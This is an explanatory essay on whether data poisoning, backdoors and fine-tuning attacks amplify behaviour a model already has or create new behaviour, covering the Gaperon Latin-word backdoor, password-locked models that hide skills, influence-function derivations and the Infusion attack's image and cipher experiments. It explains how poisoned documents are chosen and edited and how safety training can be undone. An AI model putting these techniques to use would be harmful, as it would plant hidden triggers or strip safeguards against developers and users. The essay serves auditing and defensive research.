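# Do training-time attacks amplify behaviour a model already has, or create new behaviour? The evidence and the tests

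## What it means for a model to have a behaviour already

A training-time attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's training data or fine-tuning, meant to alter what the model does later. An attacker might slip edited web pages into the text a language model learns from, or train a finished model a little further on examples of something its developer tried to prevent. Such attacks can work, but it is less clear whether they create new behaviour or mostly strengthen behaviour the model already had. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that its method of editing training documents "primarily amplifies existing behavior".

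Whether they are right depends a lot on what "existing" means, and it can mean at least four things. Telling these meanings apart requires some background on how language models learn and how researchers measure what the models do.

### Training, probability and cross-entropy

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and repeatedly drawing tokens from these probabilities produces a reply. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of general text (pre-training), then on smaller, more specific collections (fine-tuning). A behaviour is a tendency to give a certain kind of output to a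 certain kind of input, and neither stage of training stores it as a separate item. The most direct measure of a behaviour is its probability.

Researchers often express that probability as a cross-entropy or as log-odds. The cross-entropy (CE) of an output is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is also the length of the message needed to send the output when sender and receiver use the model's own probabilities as their code, so less likely outputs need longer messages. The log-odds of an output is log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of its odds, so adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

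Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of a French reply by ten in two models, one that almost never replies in French and one that does so half the time. With natural logarithms, the numbers come out like this:

| Starting model | Probability, before → after | CE, before → after | Change in CE | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely replies in French | 0.001 → 0.0099 | 6.908 → 4.614 | −2.294 | +2.303 |
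| Replies in French half the time | 0.5 → 0.909 | 0.693 → 0.095 | −0.598 | +2.303 |

The attack shifted both models by the same amount in log-odds. The change in cross-entropy was nearly four times as large for the model that started with a lower probability of the behaviour. But that model's probability barely changed, while the other's moved by 41 percentage points. The same attack can therefore seem to favour weak or strong behaviours, depending on the scale.

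### Poisoning, backdoors and fine-tuning attacks

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. The attack is called data poisoning if the adversary controls part of the training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make a model worse, attacks that change its output on chosen inputs, and backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that the poisoned model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. In NIST's example, a small square of white pixels makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen label. In a run-time attack, by contrast, the attacker gives a finished model a misleading input without changing its parameters.

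In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains a finished model further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The attacker picks all the new examples and decides when to stop, and so has much more power than a poisoner, who usually controls only a small part of someone else's data. Whether attacks amplify existing behaviour or create new behaviour may therefore have a different answer for each.

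*Gaperon* (2025) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. It describes a family of English–French language models whose developers mixed 25,600 poisoned samples into the pre-training text so that a sequence of three Latin words would switch the output from English to French. In the largest model, the switch worked 99.3% of the time. The starting model, which here means the model as it would have been without the poisoned samples, would still have learned French from ordinary French text, but it would not have linked those three words to French. Did the poisoning amplify an existing behaviour or create a new one?

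### Four senses of "already has"

In the strictest sense, a model already has a behaviour if the starting model produces it at a measurable rate, which is found by sampling many replies and counting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "exhibits" for a model that responds well across inputs typical of the task. The clean model might reply in French to one in a thousand English prompts. With the Latin words added, it would presumably do so at about the same rate, and certainly nowhere near 99%.

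Whether a behaviour is measurable depends on how many samples the tester takes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3,000 samples. Counting any behaviour with a probability above zero would remove this dependence, but a model would then have every behaviour that can be written in tokens, because the last step of its computation gives every token some probability. Even a network that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give any particular ten-token sentence a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰.

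Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and further training. Behaviours in "basins" appear routinely under ordinary sampling, those in "tails" appear only after many tries, and those behind "barriers" require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Beyond these are behaviours for which the model provides no starting point. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws a similar distinction using two thresholds on the probability of solving a task, a tiny one below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which it is reliable.

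Li and Liu also write down what pure amplification looks like in one common kind of training, where the model earns rewards but pays a penalty for drifting from its starting point. For two possible outputs a and b,

log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

where p₀ is the probability before training, q the probability at the optimum, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training adds something to the starting ratio and does not wipe it out. Take an output that starts at one in a thousand against a single rival with all the rest. It draws level once the reward term reaches 6.9, and at 9.2 it is ten times as likely as the rival. An observer who looked only at the model's most likely reply would see no change at all and then a sudden switch, although nothing had happened except reweighting. Hence Li and Liu's warning that a jump in performance is not enough to show creation.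 The formula describes an idealised optimum, and a poisoned training run need not follow it.

In a looser sense, a model already has a behaviour if prompting, or a few examples, can bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model "possesses" a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate single words from French to English may ask it to act as a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary. By this test, the clean model in the running example already has the ability to write French, because it will do so if a user asks. It does not already have the behaviour of switching to French at the three Latin words, because the user has to write something like "if these words appear, answer in French", which supplies the link.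 *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related distinction between "latent" capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention on the model's internal state can elicit, and "absent" ones, which need training.

Absence in this sense is hard to show, because someone may later find a prompt that brings the behaviour out. Greenblatt and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so that ordinary prompts showed only the weak performance. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, without the password, was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers knew the skill was there because they had hidden it themselves. They point out that when fine-tuning undoes safety training in an ordinary model,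 it may be bringing out a hidden capability or putting one back in. Donoway and colleagues add that a latent capability and an absent one can have identical scores before fine-tuning, and that some of the fast early gain from fine-tuning may come from the model learning the answer format.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) see no principled limit on how many examples a model can need and still count as already having a behaviour. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, they instead measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model. The 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 scored 22.63 on English-to-French translation on the BLEU scale, which compares output with reference translations. A program of 3,992 bits, about 500 bytes, raised the score to 34.43. The model evidently already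 contained whatever else it needed for the better score. This measure treats having a behaviour as a matter of degree, which seems right.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation. At each layer, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a line in the space of those numbers. The average difference between the activations for French sentences and for their English counterparts gives a candidate French direction. It counts as a French direction only if pushing the activations along it, or blocking it, changes the language of the output, because a correlation alone could be a by-product of something else. In this third sense, a model already has a behaviour if it has a working direction for it. A model can have such a direction even for something it almost never does. For example, a model that reliably declines to write insults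 needs some way to recognise them.

For the Latin trigger, finding a French direction in the clean model only partly settles whether the model already had the behaviour. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found signs that the trigger's signal crosses the middle layers outside the ordinary French direction and joins the usual mechanism for French output only at the end. The clean model also had no evident reason to develop a direction for detecting that the trigger's three words had just appeared.

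In the loosest sense, a starting model already has a behaviour if it has the components from which training can assemble it. Any competent language model has parts that recognise sequences of words and parts that govern the output language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, argue from the overlap between the two in the Gaperon models that triggers co-opt existing components and form no new circuits. Writing French on request passes all of these tests. Switching to French at the trigger passes on components, fails on rate and fair prompting, and very probably fails on internal direction.

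### When any component counts

That last pass was easy to get. Someone can call any attack amplification by breaking the new behaviour into parts until the model already had each one. In the limit the parts are the tokens of the vocabulary, and then no attack on a language model has ever created anything. At the other extreme, if a behaviour is defined as an exact reply to an exact input at an exact probability, every attack creates something. No experiment could count against either position.

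For the claim that a model already has a behaviour to be testable, researchers must define the behaviour as a pairing of inputs with outputs, specify what "has" means and set a threshold, all before the attack. If the claim relies on components of the behaviour, they should also name those components and state how little training should be enough to join them. They also need at least one case that their criterion would class as absent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their adaptation methods to a version of Olmo3-7B with random parameters, which shares the trained model's architecture and vocabulary and so has its "components" only in a trivial sense. On grade-school mathematics problems, the random network never scored above 1.1%, while the pre-trained one reached 67.6%, which shows that their measure can class a behaviour as absent.

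Counting bits also shows why the trigger example feels ambiguous. The Latin sequence is nine tokens long. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, specifying any nine of them takes at most 153 bits, or roughly 20 bytes, plus a short instruction to switch language. (Training the rule into a model takes far more data, as the 25,600 samples show.) Those 20 bytes are negligible compared with everything a model must learn to write French, so by volume the triggered behaviour is almost all old. But they are what the attacker wanted to add, so an account of the attack can't ignore them.

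### Only, mainly, or more easily

The claim that attacks amplify existing behaviour can be weaker or stronger. "Attacks only amplify" is universal, so it is refuted by one sound case of an attack after which a model does something that the starting model lacked in the specified sense. Showing that the model lacked the behaviour takes more than failing to find it in a few tries. The Latin trigger is already a counterexample if having a behaviour means showing it at a measurable rate or under fair prompting, provided that nothing in the clean training text tied those words to French. It is not a counterexample if having a behaviour means having its components, and it is hard to think of anything that would be.

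The claim that attacks mainly amplify existing behaviour is about proportions, so a single counterexample can't refute it. To refute it, a researcher would have to choose a set of attacks and target behaviours without regard to the likely result, and then find that most of the effect was on behaviour the starting models lacked. The choice of set matters because a collection of published backdoors will make creation look normal, while a collection of attacks that remove refusals will make amplification look normal. Rosser and colleagues make a claim about proportions, for one method, when they say "primarily".

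The claim that attacks amplify more easily than they create predicts that strengthening a behaviour the model already has takes fewer poisoned documents or training steps than installing a comparable one it lacks. The claim fails if both take about the same number. A behaviour that starts at 30% has less far to go to reach 90% than one that starts near zero, so a test has to say whether it compares what is needed to reach the same final level or to produce an equal increase in log-odds. The claim could hold even if most real attacks created something new, since attackers will use the extra documents or training steps to get the behaviour they want. It is also the claim that matters most directly for defence.

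### What depends on the answer

An auditor who tests a model before release wants to know what an attacker could later get out of it. If attacks only strengthen what the model already produces at a measurable rate, a large enough sampling run would find all of it. If attacks can also strengthen whatever a fair prompt brings out, the auditor needs skilled people to search for prompts and can never be sure the search is complete. If attacks need only the components of a behaviour, the auditor has to include everything those components could combine to do, and the audit predicts very little. Greenblatt and colleagues say their prompt-based definition covers what someone could exploit through an ordinary interface but leaves out what a user with fine-tuning access could easily elicit, which is what a training-time attacker would exploit.

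The other decision is whether to remove a dangerous capability before publishing a model's parameters. Removal protects against attacks that can only amplify existing behaviour, provided the capability is gone and not just hidden. The password-locked models looked incapable under ordinary prompts, but one demonstration was often enough to unlock them. If attacks can also create behaviour, removal still makes the attacker's task harder, and its value depends on how much harder. Donoway and colleagues expect a real difference: people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent capability, while teaching one from scratch has a higher and more predictable information barrier. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to express the danger of a release as the number of bits by which access to the model shortens the shortest program for a harmful task. If that number is small,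 publishing the parameters gives an attacker little help. Nobody can measure it directly yet, because their experiments give only upper limits on the program's length with the model, and the length without any model is even harder to estimate.

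## What theory predicts about small changes to training

Retraining a large model to test every possible edit to its training documents would take an attacker far too much compute. Influence functions estimate the effect of an edit without retraining. *Under the Influence* (2026) traces them to the robust statistics of the 1970s. Rosser and colleagues used influence functions to design their attack, so the assumptions behind these estimates affect how we should interpret their claim about amplification.

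### From an edited document to a changed behaviour

Let θ stand for all of a model's parameters and z for one training example. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits that example. For a language model it is the cross-entropy of the text. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss over all n examples. At that lowest point the average loss is flat, so its slopes are all zero:

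(1/n) Σᵢ ∇θL(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0

The symbol ∇θ means a list of slopes, one for each parameter.

Now the attacker replaces z with an edited version, z + δ. For an image, δ is the change in each pixel. For text, it is a change in the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The derivation makes the replacement gradually, by moving a small weight ε from the original to the edited version. The lowest point then shifts by some amount Δθ, to wherever the slopes cancel again:

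(1/n) Σᵢ ∇θL(zᵢ, θ̂ + Δθ) + ε[∇θL(z + δ, θ̂) − ∇θL(z, θ̂)] ≈ 0

The sum started at zero, and for a small shift it becomes roughly HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope of the average loss changes as each parameter moves. Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so a full replacement means ε = 1/n, and solving for the shift gives

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇θL(z + δ, θ̂) − ∇θL(z, θ̂)]

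If the edit is small too, the difference in brackets is approximately [∇z∇θL]δ. The table ∇z∇θL records how much the slope for each parameter changes when one number in the example changes. This gives the formula that Rosser and colleagues use:

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇z∇θL] δ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The edit δ changes how hard the example pushes on each parameter. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts those changes into distances moved, which are large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The factor 1/n appears because the example is one of n, and the minus sign because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

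The last step goes from parameters to behaviour. Let f be any number that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as the log-probability of a French reply to a certain prompt. Its slopes ∇θf measure how sensitive it is to each parameter. Multiplying each parameter's shift by the matching slope and adding up the results gives

Δf ≈ ∇θf(θ̂) · Δθ

A simple example is a model with one parameter that estimates the average of n numbers, using the loss ½(θ − z)². The Hessian is 1 and the mixed slope is −1, so the formula predicts that raising one number by δ raises the parameter by δ/n, which is exactly how much the average rises. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, so Rosser and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation. They also add a constant λ along its diagonal. This damping stops nearly flat directions from producing enormous predicted shifts.

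### Sensitivity and probability

The formula evaluates every term at θ̂, the parameters of the starting model. The predicted change therefore depends only on sensitivities the starting model already has. If the behaviour does not depend on any parameter that the edits can move, the formula predicts no change. This result is much weaker than a proof that attacks amplify existing behaviour.

Suppose an edit shifts parameter A by 0.5 and parameter B by 0.01, and two replies each start with a probability of one in a thousand. The first reply's log-probability has a slope of 2 with respect to A and 0 with respect to B, and the second's has a slope of 0 with respect to A and 2 with respect to B. The predicted changes in log-probability are then 1.0 for the first reply and 0.02 for the second, a fifty-fold difference. The starting probability affects the slopes, in a way that depends on the scale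 of measurement, but so does everything else about how the network computes the reply. The derivation does not make the change proportional to the starting probability.

A model can also be quite sensitive to small amounts of training towards a behaviour it does not show at all. In the Latin-trigger example, even the clean model's log-probability of a French reply after the three words has non-zero slopes, because small changes to the last layers make French more likely after almost any prompt. A few training steps along those slopes would raise that log-probability. Whether the increase would occur only when the Latin words are present depends on whether the network's internal quantities differ between prompts with and without them.

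### Where the estimate fails

The derivation assumed a small edit, but replacing one word with another is a discrete jump. The version of the formula with the difference in brackets also works for a large edit to a single document, as long as that document is a small part of the data, but it requires a new gradient calculation for every candidate edit. The estimate is less reliable when many documents are edited at once, because it adds up their separate effects and would miss a rule that three documents establish only together. *Under the Influence* lists missing such group effects among the known weaknesses of influence functions, along with high sensitivity to the randomness of retraining.

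The derivation also assumed that the loss has one lowest point, which moves smoothly as the data change. This holds for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes how a slight change to the data can lead training to a different one. No estimate based on the slopes around the old minimum can predict where the model then ends up. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) therefore distinguishes retraining that starts from the finished model from retraining that starts from random parameters. Influence functions are closer to the first, which matches a fine-tuning attack because the attacker also starts from a finished model. They are much less reliable for predicting the effect of poisoning a pre-training corpus, where the model is trained from scratch.

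Even when calculated from a finished model, an influence estimate is reliable only if retraining moves the parameters a short distance. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examined five doubtful assumptions behind influence functions and found that researchers can deal with most of them. The exception was that the parameters of the original and altered runs drift apart as training continues, so influence becomes less predictive over time, even when the training contains no randomness. The paper illustrated this with the language model BERT and an image classifier. A few fine-tuning steps on influential examples could still correct a model's mistakes, which fits the idea that the estimate becomes less accurate as the parameters move further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,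 describes the same limitation for retraining that moves parameters far from their starting point. Rosser and colleagues found that the effect of their attack generally shrank as they lengthened retraining from one pass through the data to ten.

Many uses of influence functions involve a different quantity, the effect of giving an example more or less weight without changing its content. This can differ greatly from the effect of changing the content. In the averaging example, reweighting a number that equals the average has no effect, but moving that number by δ shifts the average by δ/n, as it would for any other number. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) shows that this is a general problem when researchers use reweighting influence to predict the effect of changed training answers. The closer the model fits its data, the closer the predicted effect is to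 zero, whatever the true effect. A defender who used only reweighting influence to look for vulnerable documents could miss the ones that the model fits best.

These failures matter for the amplification question mainly because an attack planned with influence functions can target only changes that a linear extrapolation from the starting model predicts. If such an attack fails to install new behaviour, the planning method may be the reason, and a different attack on the same model might succeed.

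### Reusing features and forming new ones

A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input and uses to produce its output. Fine-tuning might change only how much each existing feature affects the output, or it might create new features.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a formula that helps separate the two cases. It treats training as gradient flow, meaning gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A model's improvement on some test input then builds up over time from two ingredients. One is the set of errors the model is still making. The other is the tangent kernel,

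K(x, x′) = ∇θf(x) · ∇θf(x′)

which measures how much a small training step on the input x′ changes the output on x. If the kernel stays the same throughout training, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the slopes it started with. The paper cites work by Malladi and colleagues from 2023 showing that this often describes fine-tuning with prompts quite well. If the kernel changes during training, the features are changing too.

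A model can learn new behaviour even if its features stay fixed. A linear model can combine its existing features to give an input an output it never gave before. But it can't respond differently to two inputs if all its features have the same values on both. A large language model has so many features that some surely differ between prompts with and without three given Latin words, so even learning to respond to that trigger might not require a new feature.

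A network with two parameters, a and b, shows how much forming features can matter. Let the output be the product ab, start both parameters at 0.01, and train the output towards 1 with squared error. The output's slope with respect to a is b, and its slope with respect to b is a, so both slopes start at 0.01. As each parameter grows, it steepens the slope for the other, and the output gets halfway to 1 after about 4.6 units of training time. If the slopes had stayed at 0.01, this would have taken about 3,500 units, so extrapolating from the starting slopes would make the behaviour seem practically unreachable.

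Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that fine-tuning can add a feature and keep the old ones. Their network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the d numbers of the input by d weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU of the title). A unit's feature is the direction of its weights. A "teacher" network with m + 1 features produces the training answers. The network that learns from them starts with m of these features, as if from pre-training, and one spare unit whose weights are tiny and point in a random direction.

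The proof depends on training the two layers at different speeds. The output weights, which set how much each hidden unit counts, adjust immediately to their best values, while the hidden weights move slowly. Each hidden unit's weights keep the same length and change only in direction, turning at a speed proportional to one over the length squared. A spare unit with very short weights therefore turns quickly while the old features barely move. The main theorem relies on the limit where the spare unit's length goes to zero, in which the old features do not move at all. The output weights of the old features first compensate for the missing feature, then return to their proper values as the spare unit lines up with it.

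With high probability, the alignment between the spare unit and the missing feature, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is at least

1 − e^(−c(t − Cm))

at every time t after Cm, where c and C are constants. This requires a number of samples proportional to d, written O(d), however many features the network already had. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of md samples.

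The assumptions are strong. The inputs are Gaussian noise, the teacher's features are equal in length and at right angles to each other, and pre-training has recovered the old features perfectly. The number of old features m must exceed some constant, and d must be at least on the order of m². Otherwise the spare unit could too easily start near a bad local minimum and get stuck. Boursier and Flammarion relaxed some of these assumptions in an experiment with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and teacher features that were not at right angles. They used 4,000 samples, fewer than the teacher's 10,500 hidden weights. Training only the output layer could not form the missing feature, so the test error got stuck at a mediocre level. Training both layers at the same speed fitted the training data almost perfectly but distorted the old features and did worse on new data. The two-speed method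 did much better, though it needed many more passes through the data.

The proof also covers starts where the spare unit's alignment with the missing feature is slightly negative, down to roughly −1/m, so the unit can begin by pointing a little away from the feature it later learns. This answers the objection that training only enlarged a trace of the feature already present in the unit's random direction. In the sense of an internal direction, this network lacked the feature and then acquired it, which is enough to refute any general principle that fine-tuning only reuses what is there. The result is not evidence about how often real attacks do the same, because every sample in this setting comes from the new task, unlike in data poisoning. It also shows why a network can learn something new with little training, because the old features already account for most of the answer and only one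 feature is left to learn.

### Counting the information that fine-tuning adds

Since training can either reuse or create, researchers would like a measurement that tells them which has happened. Donoway and colleagues propose the excess description length (EDL), which counts how much generalisable information a model takes from its fine-tuning data. Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical copies of a model. Both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the answers. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities, both train their copies on it in the same way, and they go on to the next. The cost of each answer is the model's loss on it just before training on it. The EDL is the total cost, minus what the same number of fresh answers would cost under the final model:

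EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and answer, θᵢ₋₁ are the parameters just before training on them, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. There are n training examples, θ* are the final parameters, and L_test is the average loss on held-out examples. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the losses before each of five updates are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and the final test loss is 0.4. The answers cost 4.3 nats in total. Five fresh ones would cost 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 nats under the final model, so the EDL is 2.3 nats. Other learners could start and finish at the same loss but take a different route:

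| Learner | Loss before each update | Total cost | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves after one example | 2.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 nats |
| Improves over three examples | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.3 nats |
| Improves slowly | 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 | 6.9 | 4.9 nats |

Comparing performance before and after training would not distinguish them. On a graph of loss against examples, the EDL is the area between the learning curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses nearly the same area, but measures the final level on the training examples. Donoway and colleagues measure it on held-out examples, so memorising the training set does not count as learning.

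They illustrate this with random labels. If each answer is one of ten labels chosen at random, the best possible prediction gives every label a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.3 nats per answer both during training and afterwards. The difference is zero, however much the model is trained. The expected EDL cannot be negative if no training step makes the model worse on average. Overfitting can break this condition and make the value negative.

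Another toy model, which they call hypothesis collapse, explains how one example can have a large effect. A learner considers m possible rules equally likely, then sees an example that only one of them fits. Its uncertainty about the rule falls by log m. Donoway and colleagues state that the example contributes log k to the EDL, where k is the number of possible labels, but the two conditions in their proposition can both hold only if k equals m. A simpler case that shows the same effect has eight equally likely rules and a yes-or-no question to which only one rule gives the answer yes. A yes has a probability of one eighth, so it provides three bits of information and identifies the right rule. (The average over both possible answers can never exceed one bit.) On this account, fine-tuning that elicits a latent capability needs very little data because it picks one rule from a short list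 the model already has.

Coverage limits how much a rule can improve the average loss. A rule that lowers the loss by Δ on a fraction π of inputs lowers the average by only πΔ. For a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one prompt in ten thousand, a drop of 5 nats on triggered prompts lowers the average by 0.0005 nats, which no one would notice in an ordinary test set. Coverage also matters when a task consists of many separate pieces that the model must see one by one. With K equally common pieces, the EDL per example rises until about 1.79K examples and then falls. For a hundred pieces, the peak comes after 179 examples, by which time the model has seen about 83 of the pieces. Donoway and colleagues expect the early rise when a model is acquiring a capability it lacked.

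EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data. A lower learning rate can leave the final loss unchanged but increase the number of bits needed to encode the answers during training. In the table above, the slow learner might be the fast one with a smaller step size. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence appropriate because algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information. But it means that a single EDL value cannot show whether a capability was latent, and that comparisons between models or tasks are valid only with the algorithm held fixed.

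### The companion experiments

The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports different patterns for eliciting and teaching on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues found that, as the dataset grows, the EDL per token falls steadily when fine-tuning elicits a capability but rises at first when it teaches one. They observed these patterns in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information when the model already had the capability, in many cases a few bits from a single example.

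In their most persuasive test, the researchers took a task that had shown the teaching pattern and first taught the model the underlying skill in another form, such as multiplication written with operator symbols. The task then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they did not have to infer its presence from the speed of learning. When they shuffled the labels at random, the EDL dropped to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

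The experiments also covered fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. These methods performed worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL per trainable parameter passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. The theory does not yet explain these values. Earlier experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

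These patterns indicate how much a model had left to learn, which is not quite the same as whether it already had the behaviour. Boursier and Flammarion's network lacks a feature entirely, yet it needs far less data than a network starting from nothing. Low EDL could therefore mean that the behaviour was latent, or that the model had everything it needed except one small piece. The Latin trigger may be such a piece. Donoway and colleagues also say that EDL does not reveal the mechanism behind an improvement.

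They developed it for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so applying it to attacks is an extension. It carries over most easily to a fine-tuning attack in which every example demonstrates the target behaviour. An investigator can add up the losses on those examples and test on held-out examples of the same kind. For a backdoor, the test set must consist of triggered prompts, or averaging over untriggered ones will hide the effect.

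The definition is harder to apply to poisoned pre-training, because the model is learning everything else at the same time. An early poisoned sample that switches to French has a high loss simply because the model doesn't know any French yet, and a plain sum of losses would attribute learning the whole language to the attack. The definition does not fit an attack like that of Rosser and colleagues at all, which edits documents without demonstrating the target behaviour. The edited documents and the target behaviour come from different distributions, so the difference between their losses no longer measures what the model has learned about the target.

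## The Infusion experiments

Most poisoning attacks add examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. For instance, an attacker who wants an image classifier to mistake cats for ships adds pictures of cats labelled "ship" to its training data. Rosser and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get a similar result by slightly editing documents already in the training data instead. They used an image classifier, a model that encrypts text and a small language model trained on children's stories. The attack worked well on images and much less well on text. Their claim about amplification is based mainly on the encryption model.

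### How the attack works

The attacker starts with a fully trained model and a number to increase, such as the probability that the model labels a particular photograph a ship. The attacker uses influence functions to pick the hundred training documents that lower that number the most, then uses the formula for edited examples to find small changes to those documents that should raise it. Finally, the attacker restores a copy of the model from near the end of its training, repeats the rest of training with the edited documents in place of the originals, and measures the number again.

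The choice of documents matters a lot. Rosser and colleagues also tried editing a hundred random images, the hundred that already pushed the number up, and the last hundred in the training order. All three choices had much weaker effects.

The idea goes back to Koh and Liang, who in 2017 used it on a classifier that told dogs from fish. By editing two training images, they could flip 77% of the labels it gave to test images. They retrained with the network's features frozen, so the attack could only change how much each existing feature counted. The classifier still gave test images labels it had not given them before. The Latin trigger is hard to classify because it also produces a new result from old parts.

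### Images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For each of 200 test photographs, Rosser and colleagues tried to raise the probability that a classifier gave to each of the ten classes in turn, for a total of 2,000 runs. In each run they edited 100 of the 45,000 training images, about 0.2%, and retrained the classifier for one pass through the data. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 runs, by 23 percentage points on average. The target class was the classifier's top choice in 10% of the runs before the attack and in 37% afterwards.

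The 10% follows from the design, because each photograph's top class is the target in exactly one of its ten runs. In the other 1,800 runs, where the target was not already the top class, the attack changed the label in 547 (30%). It never displaced a target that was already the top class.

Random noise had almost no effect when it replaced the calculated edits, so arbitrary changes to a hundred images do not explain the result. Inserting a few copies of the test photograph with the target label worked better than Infusion when Rosser and colleagues compared the two on the same photographs and targets. Their description of Infusion as competitive with inserting explicit poison is therefore a little generous. But insertion leaves mislabelled pictures in the data for a defender to find, and Infusion does not.

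The Infusion experiments also tested whether images edited to attack one network would affect another. The tests ran in both directions between a ResNet, a deep network with shortcuts between its layers, and a simpler convolutional network. The attack transferred for some photographs but not others. Two networks trained on the same images probably confuse similar classes, so partial transfer is unsurprising whether or not the attack amplifies existing behaviour.

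The effect faded as Rosser and colleagues lengthened retraining, up to a full run from an untrained network. They attribute this to growing errors in the linear estimate and to the extra chance a longer run gives the model to recover from the poisoned data. They conclude there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive a full pre-training run, or the further training developers do afterwards.

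### Whether the image attack amplified anything

A classifier of this kind gives a photograph the same top label every time, so in the 1,800 runs where the target was not the top choice, repeated queries to the starting model would never have returned the target label. The attack therefore created 547 new behaviours if having a behaviour means producing it at a measurable rate, but none if it means having the components, because the classifier already had a ship class and could already recognise ships. Before the attack, the classifier also gave "ship" some small probability for every photograph, and the attack raised that probability.

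The average increase in log-odds was 5.14, with a standard deviation of 1.80. An increase of 5.14 multiplies the odds of the target class by about 170:

| Probability of the target class before | After |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 15% |
| 1% | 63% |

If an attack gave every target exactly this increase, the top label would still change almost only where the classifier had already given the target a probability of about half a percent or more. Counting changed labels would therefore make the attack look like amplification.

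The real attack was not perfectly even. The averages can't show whether its log-odds gains were larger for classes that started out more likely, but the individual runs could. Those runs would test amplification better than the text experiments, because the attack clearly works on images.

### Ciphers as rotations

In the second experiment, Rosser and colleagues trained a transformer with 4.8 million parameters on 30,000 Caesar ciphers. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z. With a shift of 3, A becomes D and Z becomes C. The prompt contains a shift and some text, and the model writes the encrypted version. The attack tries to make the model use a different shift, for example 9 when the prompt specifies 16.

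Encrypting a letter this way is modular addition. If the letters of an alphabet of size N are numbered 0 to N − 1, a shift of s turns letter x into x + s, minus N if the total reaches N. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how small transformers do this kind of addition. The networks place the numbers around a circle and add by rotating. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by examining the weights and removing parts of the computation to see what broke.

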